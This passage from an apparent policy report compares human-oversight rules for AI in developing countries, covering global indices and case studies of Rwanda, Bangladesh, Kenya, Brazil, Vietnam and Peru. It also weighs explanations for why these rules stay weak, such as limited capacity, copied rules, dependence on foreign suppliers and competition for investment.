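The estimate could be too low because many data protection laws contain a binding right to contest automated decisions. The index counts the EU's GDPR as an oversight framework, but its researchers may not have treated every country's data protection law the same way. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) counts 35 African countries with data protection laws. At least 20 of these must be among the index's 39 African countries, yet only 15 of the 39 had an oversight framework. Either the other countries' data protection laws have no clause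 on automated decisions, or the researchers didn't always count laws that have one.

Counting the countries with an oversight framework can mislead about how strong the requirements are. In the Middle East, seven of the ten countries had one, a much higher share than in South and Central America. But only 6% of the Middle East's frameworks across all topics were binding, compared with 34% in South and Central America.

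### How the EU AI Act widens the gap

Since the index's first edition in 2024, developing countries have adopted frameworks quickly. The average number of topics they cover rose by 83%, from 2.5 to 4.7, while the average for developed countries rose by 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. But because developed countries started far ahead, the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

The gap in binding rules grew much more. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 new cases in which a country gained enforceable rules on a topic, and 67 of them were in developed countries. A single law, the EU AI Act, accounts for 51 cases because the index counts it once for each topic it covers in each EU member state.

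Without the 51 cases that result from the Act, developed countries would lead by only 16 to nine. But the index includes far fewer developed countries than developing ones, so developed countries would still have gained binding rules about five times as often per country.

For human oversight, the Act also makes the gap look larger than it is in practice. The index counts EU countries as having binding oversight rules, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

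### Ethical principles without legislation

National strategies also favour principles over law. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 strategies from rich and poor countries. They found that 68 endorse the ethical use of AI but fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. At least 39 strategies, more than half, therefore endorse ethical AI without focusing on law.

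This study can't show how many governments promise human oversight because its codebook has no category for it. The closest codes are "Human-centric" and "Safe and Responsible AI", and a strategy could qualify for either without giving anyone the power to stop a system. A strategy's lack of focus on legislation is also only weak evidence that the country has no relevant law, since governments can legislate separately. Still, the research project ENSURED (2025) offers similar evidence, noting that the vast majority of the more than 1,300 national and international AI policies in the OECD's database are non-binding.

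Some African governments may have borrowed ethical language from the African Union's continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies match it more closely than EU members' strategies match the EU's, and they suggest that governments with limited capacity used it as a template. Copying can't explain every match, since Mauritius published its first strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union adopted its own. But where a government did copy a commitment to ethical AI, the wording is weak evidence that it has decided who will oversee which systems.

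### What do governments do after adopting a framework?

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 45% of framework cases in developing countries, compared with 66% in developed ones. These figures cover all 17 topics. The test for implementation is fairly easy to pass, because a training course or public awareness campaign can count, as can a working regulator.

Of the 104 countries with at least one active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had independent oversight bodies and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. (A later chapter of the index puts the last two figures at 29 and 25.) These counts include rich countries, so the number of developing countries with an independent body that could check human oversight is probably well below 28.

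The difference matters to someone like Achieng, the Kenyan trader whose loan application was refused by software. A workshop might teach officials that automated lending needs proper human review, but it wouldn't give them the power to inspect the lender's records or make the lender reconsider her case.

Onunwa and Shehu reached similar conclusions about Africa. They reviewed 20 countries as of October 2025 and described a pattern of "ethics without accountability", in which governments mention ethics in policy documents but rarely turn it into binding rules or institutional practice. Most strategies had no indicators or reporting system to track progress, and few countries had regulators with the technical capacity to audit algorithms. Human oversight was not one of the review's twelve criteria, so the review supports the index's general findings but does not provide a separate count of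 oversight rules.

Both studies rely on public evidence, which can understate or overstate how much oversight takes place. Doctors at a hospital may check its diagnostic software carefully even though the health ministry has never published a policy on it. Another country's ministry may announce an oversight programme that never reaches a hospital. Measuring what overseers do would require visits, logs and tests, which would be far more expensive in 135 countries than reading documents.

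### Why the overall scores are a poor guide

The Global Index scores countries out of 100, and developing countries average 27 compared with 55 for developed ones. Human oversight makes up only about 3% of the score, so a government with no oversight framework or initiative could lose at most about three points, which it could easily make up in other areas.

Another 30% of the score comes from broader conditions, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. Tunisia, for example, scores 16 overall despite getting zero for AI policy. Countries also lose few points when their governments misuse AI. The largest penalty, for four or more kinds of misuse, is a tenth of the country's score. The index found credible evidence in 35 countries of state systems that pose unacceptable risks, more than half of them involving mass biometric surveillance.

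Onunwa and Shehu's scores are even less informative about oversight. They score countries out of 24. Three of their criteria cover law, ethics and monitoring, but another three cover regional engagement, international engagement and foreign investment. Kenya scored 19 even though its AI bill was still a draft and its strategy lacked clear reporting mechanisms. Onunwa and Shehu count among Kenya's strengths a $1 billion investment pledge that included a geothermal-powered data centre. Adams and colleagues report that Kenya later discontinued a geothermal data centre partnership because of the energy it would need.

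The rankings also differ. Mauritius matched Kenya's 19 points in the African review but comes 15th among the 39 African countries in the Global Index. Nigeria leads Africa in the index, while Egypt and Ethiopia lead in the review. Some of these discrepancies come from different criteria, and some may come from mistakes. For example, Onunwa and Shehu give Tanzania's total as 10 in one paragraph and 13 in another.

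Researchers can even disagree about whether a document exists. According to Onunwa and Shehu, Cameroon launched its national strategy in July 2025 but didn't make it public, while Faveri and Bhasin list it as still in progress at the end of 2025.

### Which countries count as "developing"?

The Global Index follows a United Nations classification that counts Singapore and Saudi Arabia as developing countries, along with South Sudan. Scores in this group average 27 but range from 4 for South Sudan to 63 for Brazil, which scores higher than Belgium.

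The same problem affects the finding that 78% of developing countries' frameworks are non-binding. Singapore has well-funded regulators and chose voluntary guidance for AI, while another government might want a binding law but have nobody to enforce it. The index counts both as non-binding, but they would need different remedies, and Singapore may not need one.

The index may also overstate the share of developing countries with an oversight framework. Adams and colleagues included countries where they could find suitable researchers and partner institutions, and these may be harder to find in countries with little AI policy.

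Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that weren't in English, which could bias their study in the opposite direction. They report excluding 11, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English. Those 20 include Chile, Uruguay, Colombia and Costa Rica, which have four of the five highest scores among developing countries in the Global Index.

The results also go out of date quickly. The index's evidence ends on September 30, 2025, three weeks after Peru published a binding decree that requires human review of AI-based systems. If the decree had come a month later, the index would have missed the widest set of binding rules it records in any developing country.

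## What have individual developing countries done?

Peru and Vietnam have AI laws in force that require human oversight. Lawmakers in Kenya and Brazil have written similar duties into bills, while the governments of Rwanda and Bangladesh have made commitments in policies. The six can be compared by what each text requires, who must act on it, who enforces it, and what has been set up so far. Several of these countries also have data protection laws that let people contest automated decisions, but those laws don't set out how an organisation should oversee a system from day to day.

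### Rwanda

Rwanda's National AI Policy is mainly a plan for adopting AI. It covers skills, computing power, data, and the use of AI in government and business, and it leaves ethics largely to guidelines. Because the policy is soft law, a hospital in Kigali would not break any rule in it by running diagnostic software with nobody checking the results.

The cabinet approved the policy in April 2023. Chowdhury and Das (2026) give the same date in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. Kimumwe's date of 2019 is too early.

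According to Kimumwe, Rwanda's AI policy divides responsibility among three public bodies. A Responsible AI Office in the ICT ministry is in charge of implementation. The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority writes the ethical guidelines, and the National Cyber Security Authority checks that AI systems comply with data protection law.

An advantage of this division is that the two authorities already exist, so Rwanda doesn't have to create a new regulator. But a patient who suspects that no doctor looked at her scan would have trouble knowing where to complain. The cyber security authority could ask whether the hospital handled her data lawfully, and the utilities regulator could point to its guidelines. Neither has a clear duty to find out whether a doctor checks the software's results. The Responsible AI Office could decide who handles such a complaint, but Chowdhury and Das reported in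 April 2026 that it had not yet opened.

Funding is one difficulty. Chowdhury and Das put the cost of Rwanda's AI policy at US$76.5 million over five years, and Rwanda had raised US$1.2 million, less than 2% of that, as of 2023. That was the policy's first year, so the shortfall could be much smaller now. Kimumwe adds that Rwanda funds the policy project by project. Under that arrangement, a donor who pays for a diagnostic tool doesn't necessarily pay for anyone to supervise the hospitals that use it.

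Rwanda has carried out other digital plans. Chowdhury and Das note that the share of people online rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024, and they praise the country's five-year AI policy for concentrating on a few problems, such as access to healthcare. But three years into that policy, Rwanda still had no general requirement for human oversight of AI and no office open to coordinate one.

### Bangladesh

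*Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) describes a January 2026 draft of Bangladesh's National AI Policy 2026–2030, which sets out four levels of risk. High-risk systems need an algorithmic impact assessment, human oversight and transparency. People affected by automated decisions should get an explanation, a way to contest the result and a route to human review. The draft also prohibits some uses, including social scoring and real-time biometric surveillance in public places.

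As written, this resembles the EU's AI Act, which Wasif names as one of the policy's models. But a policy can't bind a private bank unless a law backs it, and this one's legal status is uncertain. The government's ICT Division was still accepting comments in late January, and the interim government was due to hand over power after an election on February 12. SOAS, a London university where one of the drafters studied, later described the policy as "published earlier this year", but that doesn't mean it was adopted. An elected government also doesn't have to carry out its predecessor's plans.

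The policy relies on bodies that nobody had set up when it came out. Chowdhury and Das count seven proposed regulatory bodies. Wasif describes two of the most important:

- The National Data Governance and Innovation Agency would coordinate the work of the ministries. It wasn't operating in January 2026, and the draft set no date for establishing it.
- The Independent Oversight Committee would need an Act of Parliament, which nobody had drafted.

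The committee would probably matter most to people with complaints. According to Chowdhury and Das, it would have quasi-judicial powers, so it could hear and decide cases somewhat as a court does. If software refused a borrower in Dhaka a loan, she could get a ruling without paying for a lawsuit. Until parliament passes the Act, she has only the policy's promise of human review and no committee to enforce it.

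Wasif sees the draft policy as working mostly through existing ministries, as the World Bank recommends for countries with limited regulatory capacity, while Chowdhury and Das, the two Melbourne researchers, think it creates too many new bodies. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the draft makes each ministry responsible for its own sector and adds new institutions above the ministries.

Chowdhury and Das, who spent a decade in the Bangladeshi civil service, also doubt that the new bodies would have suitable staff. They expect a proposed National Data Governance Authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the ICT Division, most with no background in machine learning. Such a team could check that a ministry had filed its impact assessment, but it would struggle to judge whether the ministry's reviewers could spot the AI system's mistakes.

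The draft would require the government to report every year and review the policy in 2028, and the policy would expire in 2030 unless the government renewed it. These deadlines put some pressure on the government to act, which is sensible because Bangladesh carried out almost none of the AI strategy it drafted in 2019–2020, despite its detailed roadmaps. But a review can't do much by itself. If the oversight committee opened only in 2028, the policy would have two years left.

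### Kenya

The *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (2025) commits the country to "ethical oversight in AI deployment". According to Onunga, it strongly encourages human oversight, particularly in healthcare and justice, but implementation is largely advisory. One Kenyan senator has tried to make human oversight compulsory.

The strategy is also expensive. Kimumwe reports an estimated cost of 152 billion shillings (about US$1.2 billion) over five years, or an average of 30.4 billion a year. Kenya's 2026/27 budget contains no dedicated money for it. The entire ICT sector gets 8.6 billion, mostly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Even if all of that went to the strategy, it would cover only 28% of an average year's cost.

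Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on February 19, 2026, would make human oversight a legal duty. Clause 26 requires anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system to assess its risks beforehand and take measures against them, "including human oversight". Clause 32 requires anyone who designs or deploys any AI system to provide for oversight of critical decisions, with a way for "a qualified person" to intervene or override the output where it may affect human rights, safety or the well-being of society.

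Onunga places the override duty in section 26, but the text reproduced in Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a law firm's clause-by-clause commentary, places it in clause 32. The location matters because the bill attaches criminal penalties to particular clauses. Anyone who deploys a high-risk system without the measures in clause 26 could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about US$40,000), two years in prison, or both. The bill creates no specific offence for breaching the override duty in clause 32.

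A company that provided no oversight for a high-risk system could therefore face prosecution, but one that hired a reviewer and gave her no way to change the result would have a better defence, because clause 26 mentions human oversight but does not specify what it must include. The bill's new regulator could still order the second company to comply, and could impose an administrative fine if later regulations provided for one.

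Clause 32 would require that a qualified person be able to step in, but not that anyone approve each decision, so a human on the loop would be enough. The minister for ICT would issue regulations on which decisions count as critical and how overrides must work, but the clause doesn't require the minister to define "qualified".

The bill would still make a practical difference to Achieng, the trader in Kisumu. It treats finance as a high-risk sector, so her lender would probably have to assess the model's effect on human rights before using it and keep records of its inputs and outputs for at least five years. Inspectors could enter the lender's offices after reasonable notice, demand the records and summon the clerk who takes only seconds to confirm each refusal. The bill doesn't require the lender to record how long each review takes or how often the clerk disagrees with the software, so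 inspectors might have to measure both themselves.

The bill's drafting needs work, however. One clause requires the "user" of a system to offer human intervention when an automated decision significantly affects someone, but the bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. A literal reading would make Achieng responsible for offering herself a review. A court would probably interpret the clause more sensibly, and a short amendment would fix the problem.

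### Kenya's proposed commissioner and the existing regulators

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the office could inspect systems, require information, issue enforcement notices and investigate complaints. It would also keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use.

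The office would be independent by law. The Public Service Commission would recruit and propose three candidates, and the president would appoint one with parliament's approval. The commissioner would have less protection against dismissal. The president could dismiss the commissioner for reasons such as misconduct or incompetence, on the recommendation of the ICT minister. That minister is also responsible for Kenya's AI strategy, so a commissioner who wanted to stop a popular government system might hesitate. The Public Service Commission would investigate first and the commissioner could offer a defence, which should prevent the most arbitrary dismissals.

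A single refused loan could involve three regulators. The AI Commissioner would examine the model, the Data Protection Commissioner would examine the automated decision, and the central bank licenses digital lenders. Onunga reports that critics worry about overlap with the data protection office and the Communications Authority. Oraro makes a similar point about cybercrime agencies and proposes that the law define each body's role.

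The bill partly deals with this by letting the AI Commissioner delegate any power to another regulator established by statute. This could work well for lending, since central bank inspectors already understand how lenders make decisions. But the Commissioner would decide whether to delegate, and until that happens a lender might get instructions from two offices or from none. The data protection office would also have a seat on an advisory committee, which could help the regulators coordinate but couldn't settle disputes between them.

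### Why the Kenyan bill stalled

The bill had its first reading in the Senate on April 2, 2026, and went to the committee on information, communication and technology. In August, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), from the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo, still listed the bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote.

By mid-October the Kenyan Senate committee had rejected the AI bill. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared they would drive local developers out of the market. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported in December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed, on the grounds that AI legislation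 should wait for a national policy. The full Senate can still disagree, but a private member's bill has poor prospects without the committee's support.

The committee's concern is reasonable. As Ngugi points out, Kenya's AI industry consists largely of startups with thin margins, many of which adapt free software to local problems. The bill lists whole sectors as high-risk, including agriculture and education, so two developers with an app that advises farmers on fertiliser might have to complete a human rights impact assessment or risk prison.

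This argument supports narrowing the bill more than dropping it. The committee could have removed the prison terms and limited the high-risk category to decisions such as loans, jobs and medical treatment. A bank that uses software to refuse thousands of people can afford to have someone review the refusals. The proposed fine isn't unusual for Kenya, where the Data Protection Act already allows administrative fines of up to 5 million shillings.

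Kenya's government prefers to work through existing laws. In July 2026, the ICT ministry published a draft policy on AI and emerging technologies, with comments due by August 4. *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (Issaias and Khaoma) explains that the draft proposes a programme of reforms to existing laws. Onunga also favours finishing the policy before passing a law, because legislating too early could fix institutions in place before the government has decided what they should do.

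Waiting can harm people whom automated systems already affect. According to iAfrica, Kenya's High Court issued an order on February 6, 2026, in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens rights such as privacy and equality. Such orders usually come before a full hearing, so this one doesn't establish that Kenya must pass an AI law. For now, the Data Protection Act is still the main binding protection for people like Achieng.

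### Brazil

Brazil's proposed AI law, Bill 2338/2023, has advanced further than Kenya's. The Senate passed it on December 10, 2024, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which created a special committee in 2025 to study it. The committee had not finished by the end of that year. The bill has no legal force until the deputies approve it and the president signs it. If the deputies change the text, the Senate must consider it again.

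The Senate's text sets out the overseer's powers much as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does. Overseers of a high-risk system should be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. The bill also gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to contest decisions and ask for human review. This would restore some of what President Bolsonaro's 2019 veto kept out of the data protection law.

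The text would exempt an organisation from human oversight if it could show that oversight was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that it used effective alternatives. This is realistic for a system that acts in milliseconds, because a person can't keep up and an automatic limit works better. But a benefits office with a large backlog could use "disproportionate effort" as an excuse to leave claimants without a reviewer. Much would depend on how strictly the regulator read the phrase.

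Under the Brazilian Senate's text, the country's existing data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate enforcement, while sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields. Fines could reach R$50 million (about US$9 million) per violation. The government strengthened the ANPD in September 2025 by turning it into a regulatory agency. Kenya's bill, by contrast, depends on an office that has no staff yet.

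Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies, but Bill 2338 began in the Senate. The government therefore sent Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to establish the enforcement system. If Congress passed the duties without a sound legal basis for the enforcer, companies could challenge the enforcer's powers in court.

Without waiting for the bill, Brazil's federal government has issued guidance telling civil servants to check the output of generative AI before they use it. The guidance is useful, but a citizen can't easily enforce it.

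Brazil's courts have stronger rules. In March 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of almost all of them, issued Resolution 615, which sets binding rules for their use of AI. Courts may not use systems whose results people can't review and change, so if software drafts a ruling, the judge must be able to rewrite it. Judges remain responsible for their decisions even when they use AI.

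The council can also discipline judges. In 2023, before the current resolution, it began investigating a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The resolution therefore has every element of a strong requirement. It covers only courts, though, and doesn't show how carefully busy judges read AI drafts.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law on December 10, 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. One of the law's basic principles is that people must keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in their decisions.

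Vietnam's law divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them and intervene, and must keep technical documents and logs. Deployers must use a system only for its intended purpose and maintain human oversight while it runs. Elena's supermarket would therefore have its own duties in Vietnam if its hiring tool counted as high-risk, whereas South Korea's law leaves most of those duties with the software company.

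Vietnam's law has 35 articles, compared with 113 in the EU's, because it leaves much of the detail to other documents. The prime minister issues the list of high-risk systems, and government decrees set procedures and penalties. The government can update a list or decree faster than the National Assembly can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But a lender that reads only the law can't tell whether its loan model is high-risk or what penalty it would face for ignoring the oversight duty. Officials could also weaken the requirement considerably by shortening the list, without a vote in the Assembly.

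Systems already operating when the law took effect have longer to comply. Their deadline is March 1, 2027, or September 1, 2027, in health, education and finance. A bank that has used the same loan model since 2024 can leave its review process unchanged until September 2027. The authorities may suspend an older system before its deadline if they find that it could cause serious harm.

Vietnam's approach is stricter than the EU's in one respect. It gives systems already on the market extra time to comply, whereas the EU can exempt them permanently if they remain unchanged. Companies therefore gain less by launching early in Vietnam.

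Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement of the law. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the ministry of those with medium or high risk, which gives it a list of systems to inspect. The ministry is also responsible for developing the country's AI industry, so an official who finds that nobody oversees a promising Vietnamese product may have to choose between enforcing the law and supporting the industry. The law excludes systems used solely for defence, security and intelligence-related work, where people have the least chance of discovering an error themselves.

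### Peru

Peru regulated AI in two stages. Law 31814 of July 2023 is short and mainly promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. The detailed duties are in Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, published on September 9, 2025, and in force since January 2026. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, wrote in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that Peru had one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South.

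The decree covers public bodies and private organisations. The uses it treats as high-risk include hiring and dismissing workers, assessing credit and deciding who qualifies for social programmes. Organisations must have these systems overseen by people who can intervene in the systems' decisions and correct or stop them. An employee who can only watch wouldn't meet this requirement, which makes it more definite than Oman's requirement of "control".

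Organisations in health, education, justice, security and finance have one year to comply, and those in other private sectors have between two and four. Starting with hospitals and banks makes sense because their mistakes can do the most harm. It also gives the government time to learn before thousands of smaller companies have to comply. At the end of 2026, the duties are only beginning to apply to the first group.

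Peru's supervisor is the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office. It existed long before the decree, so Peru didn't have to create an institution. But the secretariat also leads the government's digital projects. If a ministry used AI to select families for a social programme without proper review, the secretariat might be supervising a system it had encouraged the ministry to build.

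The secretariat has a larger problem, which is that the decree doesn't allow it to impose fines. In Peruvian administrative law, the power to punish must come from a statute, and the 2023 law doesn't grant that power for AI. The secretariat can issue technical rules and refer suspected violations to other authorities, such as the data protection authority, the consumer protection agency or the labour inspectorate. Those authorities can impose fines only for breaches of the laws they enforce.

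Enforcement could fail in a case like Elena's. If a Peruvian supermarket gave her 14 seconds for each application and the tool demonstrably discriminated against women, the labour inspectorate could act on the discrimination. If nobody could prove discrimination, the lack of time for a proper review might breach only the AI decree. The secretariat could tell the supermarket that it was wrong, but might be unable to penalise it.

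### The six countries compared

The table compares the six countries on the four elements of a strong requirement. It covers rules written specifically for AI and leaves out data protection laws. The entries for Rwanda are based on Kimumwe and Chowdhury and Das, and those for Bangladesh on Wasif.

| Country | Binding oversight duty? | Who must act? | What may the overseer do? | Is there a working enforcer? |
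|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | No, only a policy | No company or hospital in particular | Nothing defined | No; the Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026 |
| Bangladesh | No, only a policy | Users of high-risk systems in general | Review decisions, with no statute behind it | No; the main bodies were only proposals in early 2026 |
| Kenya | No, only a bill that a committee wants to shelve | In the bill, designers and deployers | In the bill, intervene or override | No; the commissioner exists only in the bill |
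| Brazil, in general | Only in a bill, which the Senate passed in 2024 | In the bill, organisations with high-risk systems | In the bill, disregard or reverse the output | Partly; the ANPD exists but needs the new law for this task |
| Brazil, in the courts | Yes, since 2025 | Courts and judges | Review and change the result | Yes, the National Council of Justice |
| Vietnam | Yes, since March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Oversee and intervene | Partly; a ministry is in charge, but older systems have until 2027 |
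| Peru | Yes, since January 2026 | Organisations with high-risk systems | Correct or stop the system's decisions | Partly; the secretariat has no fines of its own |

A working enforcer is the element most often missing. Outside Brazil's courts, none of the six countries has a complete one. Rwanda, Bangladesh and Kenya have no enforcer, while Brazil, Vietnam and Peru have institutions that still need legal powers, time or penalties.

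The overseer's powers are much less of a problem, at least in the written rules. Kenya's bill, Brazil's bill and Peru's decree all clearly require that the overseer be able to change the result, and a Kenyan or Brazilian legislator could reuse that wording in a later bill. The Brazilian courts also had an advantage that better wording can't provide, because the council that enforces Resolution 615 had supervised judges for almost twenty years before the resolution took effect.

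## Why do the requirements often stay weak, and what would strengthen them?

Neither Peru nor Rwanda has an institution that can fully enforce its AI requirements, but the requirements stay weak for different reasons, so a remedy that suits one country may do little for the other. Peru's congress could close the main gap in the country's AI rules by passing a law that allows fines. Rwanda's government would have to raise tens of millions of dollars to carry out its AI policy.

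People who study or work on AI policy in developing countries have offered at least six explanations. They include Chowdhury and Das, who are former civil servants, and officials from 12 African countries, who described their difficulties at a Nairobi workshop in March 2026. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* summarises what the officials said. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* draws on interviews with 20 practitioners who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

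| Explanation | Who puts it forward | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled staff and too little money | Chowdhury and Das; officials at the OECD workshop | Countries with similar incomes have similarly weak requirements |
| Rules copied from the EU without the institutions they need | Chowdhury and Das; Kimumwe; in part Onunga | Home-grown texts work better than borrowed ones |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Galdon Clavell and Magaard | Duties on foreign providers fail, while duties on local deployers can work |
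| Competition for investment | Dias | Governments that court AI companies avoid binding rules |
| Regulators without independence | Kimumwe | Regulators act against companies more readily than against ministries |
| Governments unwilling to bind themselves | Kimumwe; in part Dias | Governments skip even the steps that cost almost nothing |

The last column gives what each explanation implies, since its supporters rarely state it as a test.

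### Staff and money

Chowdhury and Das argue that the problem is structural rather than a lack of political will. They cite the AGILE Index 2025, a comparison of 40 countries in which middle-income states trail rich ones by over 40 percentage points on implementing regulation. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reports that the Global Index on Responsible AI also treats weak institutional capacity as the main obstacle in Africa.

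Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, found that Nigerian lawyers, who might have to use these institutions, also had limited confidence in their country's capacity to govern AI. Only 27 of about 400 invited lawyers answered the questionnaire, so the result may mostly reflect the views of people who were already worried.

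Funding differs widely between countries. Dias puts initial allocations for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the UK's institute in 2025. Skilled people also leave for better-paid jobs abroad, so regulators may lose inspectors they have trained.

But capacity doesn't explain why some countries have binding rules and others don't. Vietnam and Indonesia both have an average income of about US$5,000 a year, but Vietnam has a binding AI law. Chowdhury and Das mention only a 2020 strategy for Indonesia, and the ethics council it called for still didn't exist in April 2026. Singapore is far richer than either and chose voluntary guidance. Writing a law takes fewer staff than enforcing it, so a staff shortage should mainly affect enforcement. Vietnam's law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether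 that is happening there.

Oversight can also lack money because a government chooses to spend it elsewhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is funding, because people acquire auditing skills when someone pays for audits. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight and governance. As auditors, they would benefit from more spending on audits, but the figure supports their argument for Brazil. It is weak evidence about Rwanda, which had raised less than 2% of the money its policy needed.

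### Copied rules

Kimumwe complains that African governments tend to copy models from richer countries, often after little real consultation, and then find that the texts don't fit local needs. Onunga's comparison of Kenya's AI bill with the EU's AI Act is the most careful study of this. The bill copies the Act's four levels of risk but sets different duties for high-risk systems, such as human rights impact assessments. Onunga concludes that Kenya's approach is neither a straightforward copy nor a fully local design.

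The available cases don't show that home-grown texts are better implemented than copied ones, which suggests that copying itself isn't the cause. Rwanda's policy concentrates on local problems such as access to healthcare, yet its Responsible AI Office hadn't opened three years later. Kenya's Data Protection Act borrows heavily from the GDPR, and the Kenyan regulator has used it to fine lenders. Nigeria's data protection law is also close to the European text, and Okoro and colleagues report that a major Nigerian bank was fined hundreds of thousands of dollars under it in 2024. None of these fines was for poor human oversight, but they show that a borrowed law can work once somebody enforces it.

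These are only a few cases, and nobody seems to have compared copied and original texts systematically. That would be hard because most texts, like Kenya's bill, are a mixture of both.

Onunga argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that the EU's pre-sale checks presuppose qualified auditors, testing facilities and well-funded supervisors, and that Kenya doesn't have enough of any of them. This applies the capacity explanation to particular clauses, which helps a legislature decide what to borrow. Parliament could now adopt a clause letting a loan officer reverse the software's decision, since that needs no laboratory. It could leave out a clause requiring a technical audit of every high-risk system, which may need several laboratories, until there are people to do the audits.

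### Foreign suppliers

A government has less influence over a company that has no staff, servers or large market in its country. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the example of a Latin American child-welfare model they audited, which an academic centre on another continent had helped develop. When the documentation, the training process and the affected children are in three different jurisdictions, each organisation can say the duty belongs to someone else.

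The dependence extends to hardware. Dias cites a recent study reporting that 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States and that only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI. Chinese companies are another source of infrastructure. The Social Science Research Council notes that Huawei has pledged over $400 million for African data centres and 5G labs.

Philanthropy could also deepen the dependence. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that combines grants, usage credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition but worry that many services will rely on one company's model and face an uncertain future when the subsidy ends.

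However, foreign dependence explains only part of why oversight requirements stay weak. The person who oversees a system normally works for the deployer, and a Kenyan lender needs a Kenyan licence wherever its model comes from. Foreign dependence therefore can't explain why Kenya has no AI rule requiring Achieng's lender to give its clerk the power to reverse a refusal. It can explain why the clerk doesn't know how the model works, because the lender may have little power to make a foreign supplier explain the model.

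The officials in Nairobi saw few ways to influence foreign suppliers. The OECD mentions taxing the revenue those suppliers earn locally and setting conditions for access to the market. If a small country sets such conditions, the supplier may leave.

### Competition for investment

Many policymakers in developing countries see regulation as an obstacle to AI innovation and adoption, according to Dias. The Kenyan senators who wanted to shelve the AI bill had a similar concern about startups. Governments also compete for investors. For example, Nigeria's cloud policy of August 2026, as described by the law firm Templars, offers incentives to companies that build data centres and requires only defined categories of "sovereign" data to stay in the country.

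Governments may also fear retaliation. Dias points out that the EU's AI Act drew tariff threats, and suggests that poorer countries with similar rules could face the same threats and be less able to resist them. This is conjecture about AI rules, but a similar threat has been made over copyright. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that the US Trade Representative threatened to withdraw $2.38 billion in trade benefits from South Africa because of its copyright bill.

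Vietnam and Peru both want AI investment, and both adopted binding rules, so competition for investment may have more effect on what a law covers than on whether it passes. In Brazil, lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led the government to take content recommendation algorithms out of the AI bill's high-risk category, according to the Pan African Review. If that account is right, the companies reduced the number of systems that need an overseer but didn't change the overseers' powers, since the Senate's text still lets them disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output.

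### Google's part in Nigeria's strategy

Critics of corporate influence cite Nigeria most often. Its draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, by the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy (2024), refers to a Google report called "AI Sprinters". That report recommends a cloud-first policy for every government agency, as well as training, better data systems and "AI-enabling regulation". According to the draft, these considerations "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". Just Security attributes similar wording to the version launched in April 2025, and points out that a cloud-first policy benefits Google's cloud business.

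Other technology companies besides Google were involved. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the final text from Nigeria's national AI centre, has 151 entries in its list of contributors. Twenty-two are from five large technology companies (seven from Huawei, five each from Meta and Microsoft, three from Amazon and two from Google), and one is from the data protection regulator. Academics far outnumber the company staff, and the list doesn't show what any contributor asked for or got.

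One part of the criticism is wrong, namely Chowdhury and Das's claim that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development. Oluka (2025) dates Google's announcement to November 28, 2025, seven months after the strategy's launch, so the money can't have paid for the drafting. Google's regional director says the money is for AI skills and online safety (Balogun, in *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*). Google and the national AI centre had earlier set up a joint fund for startups (Google, *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators*), but it was worth only 100 million naira (less than US$100,000).

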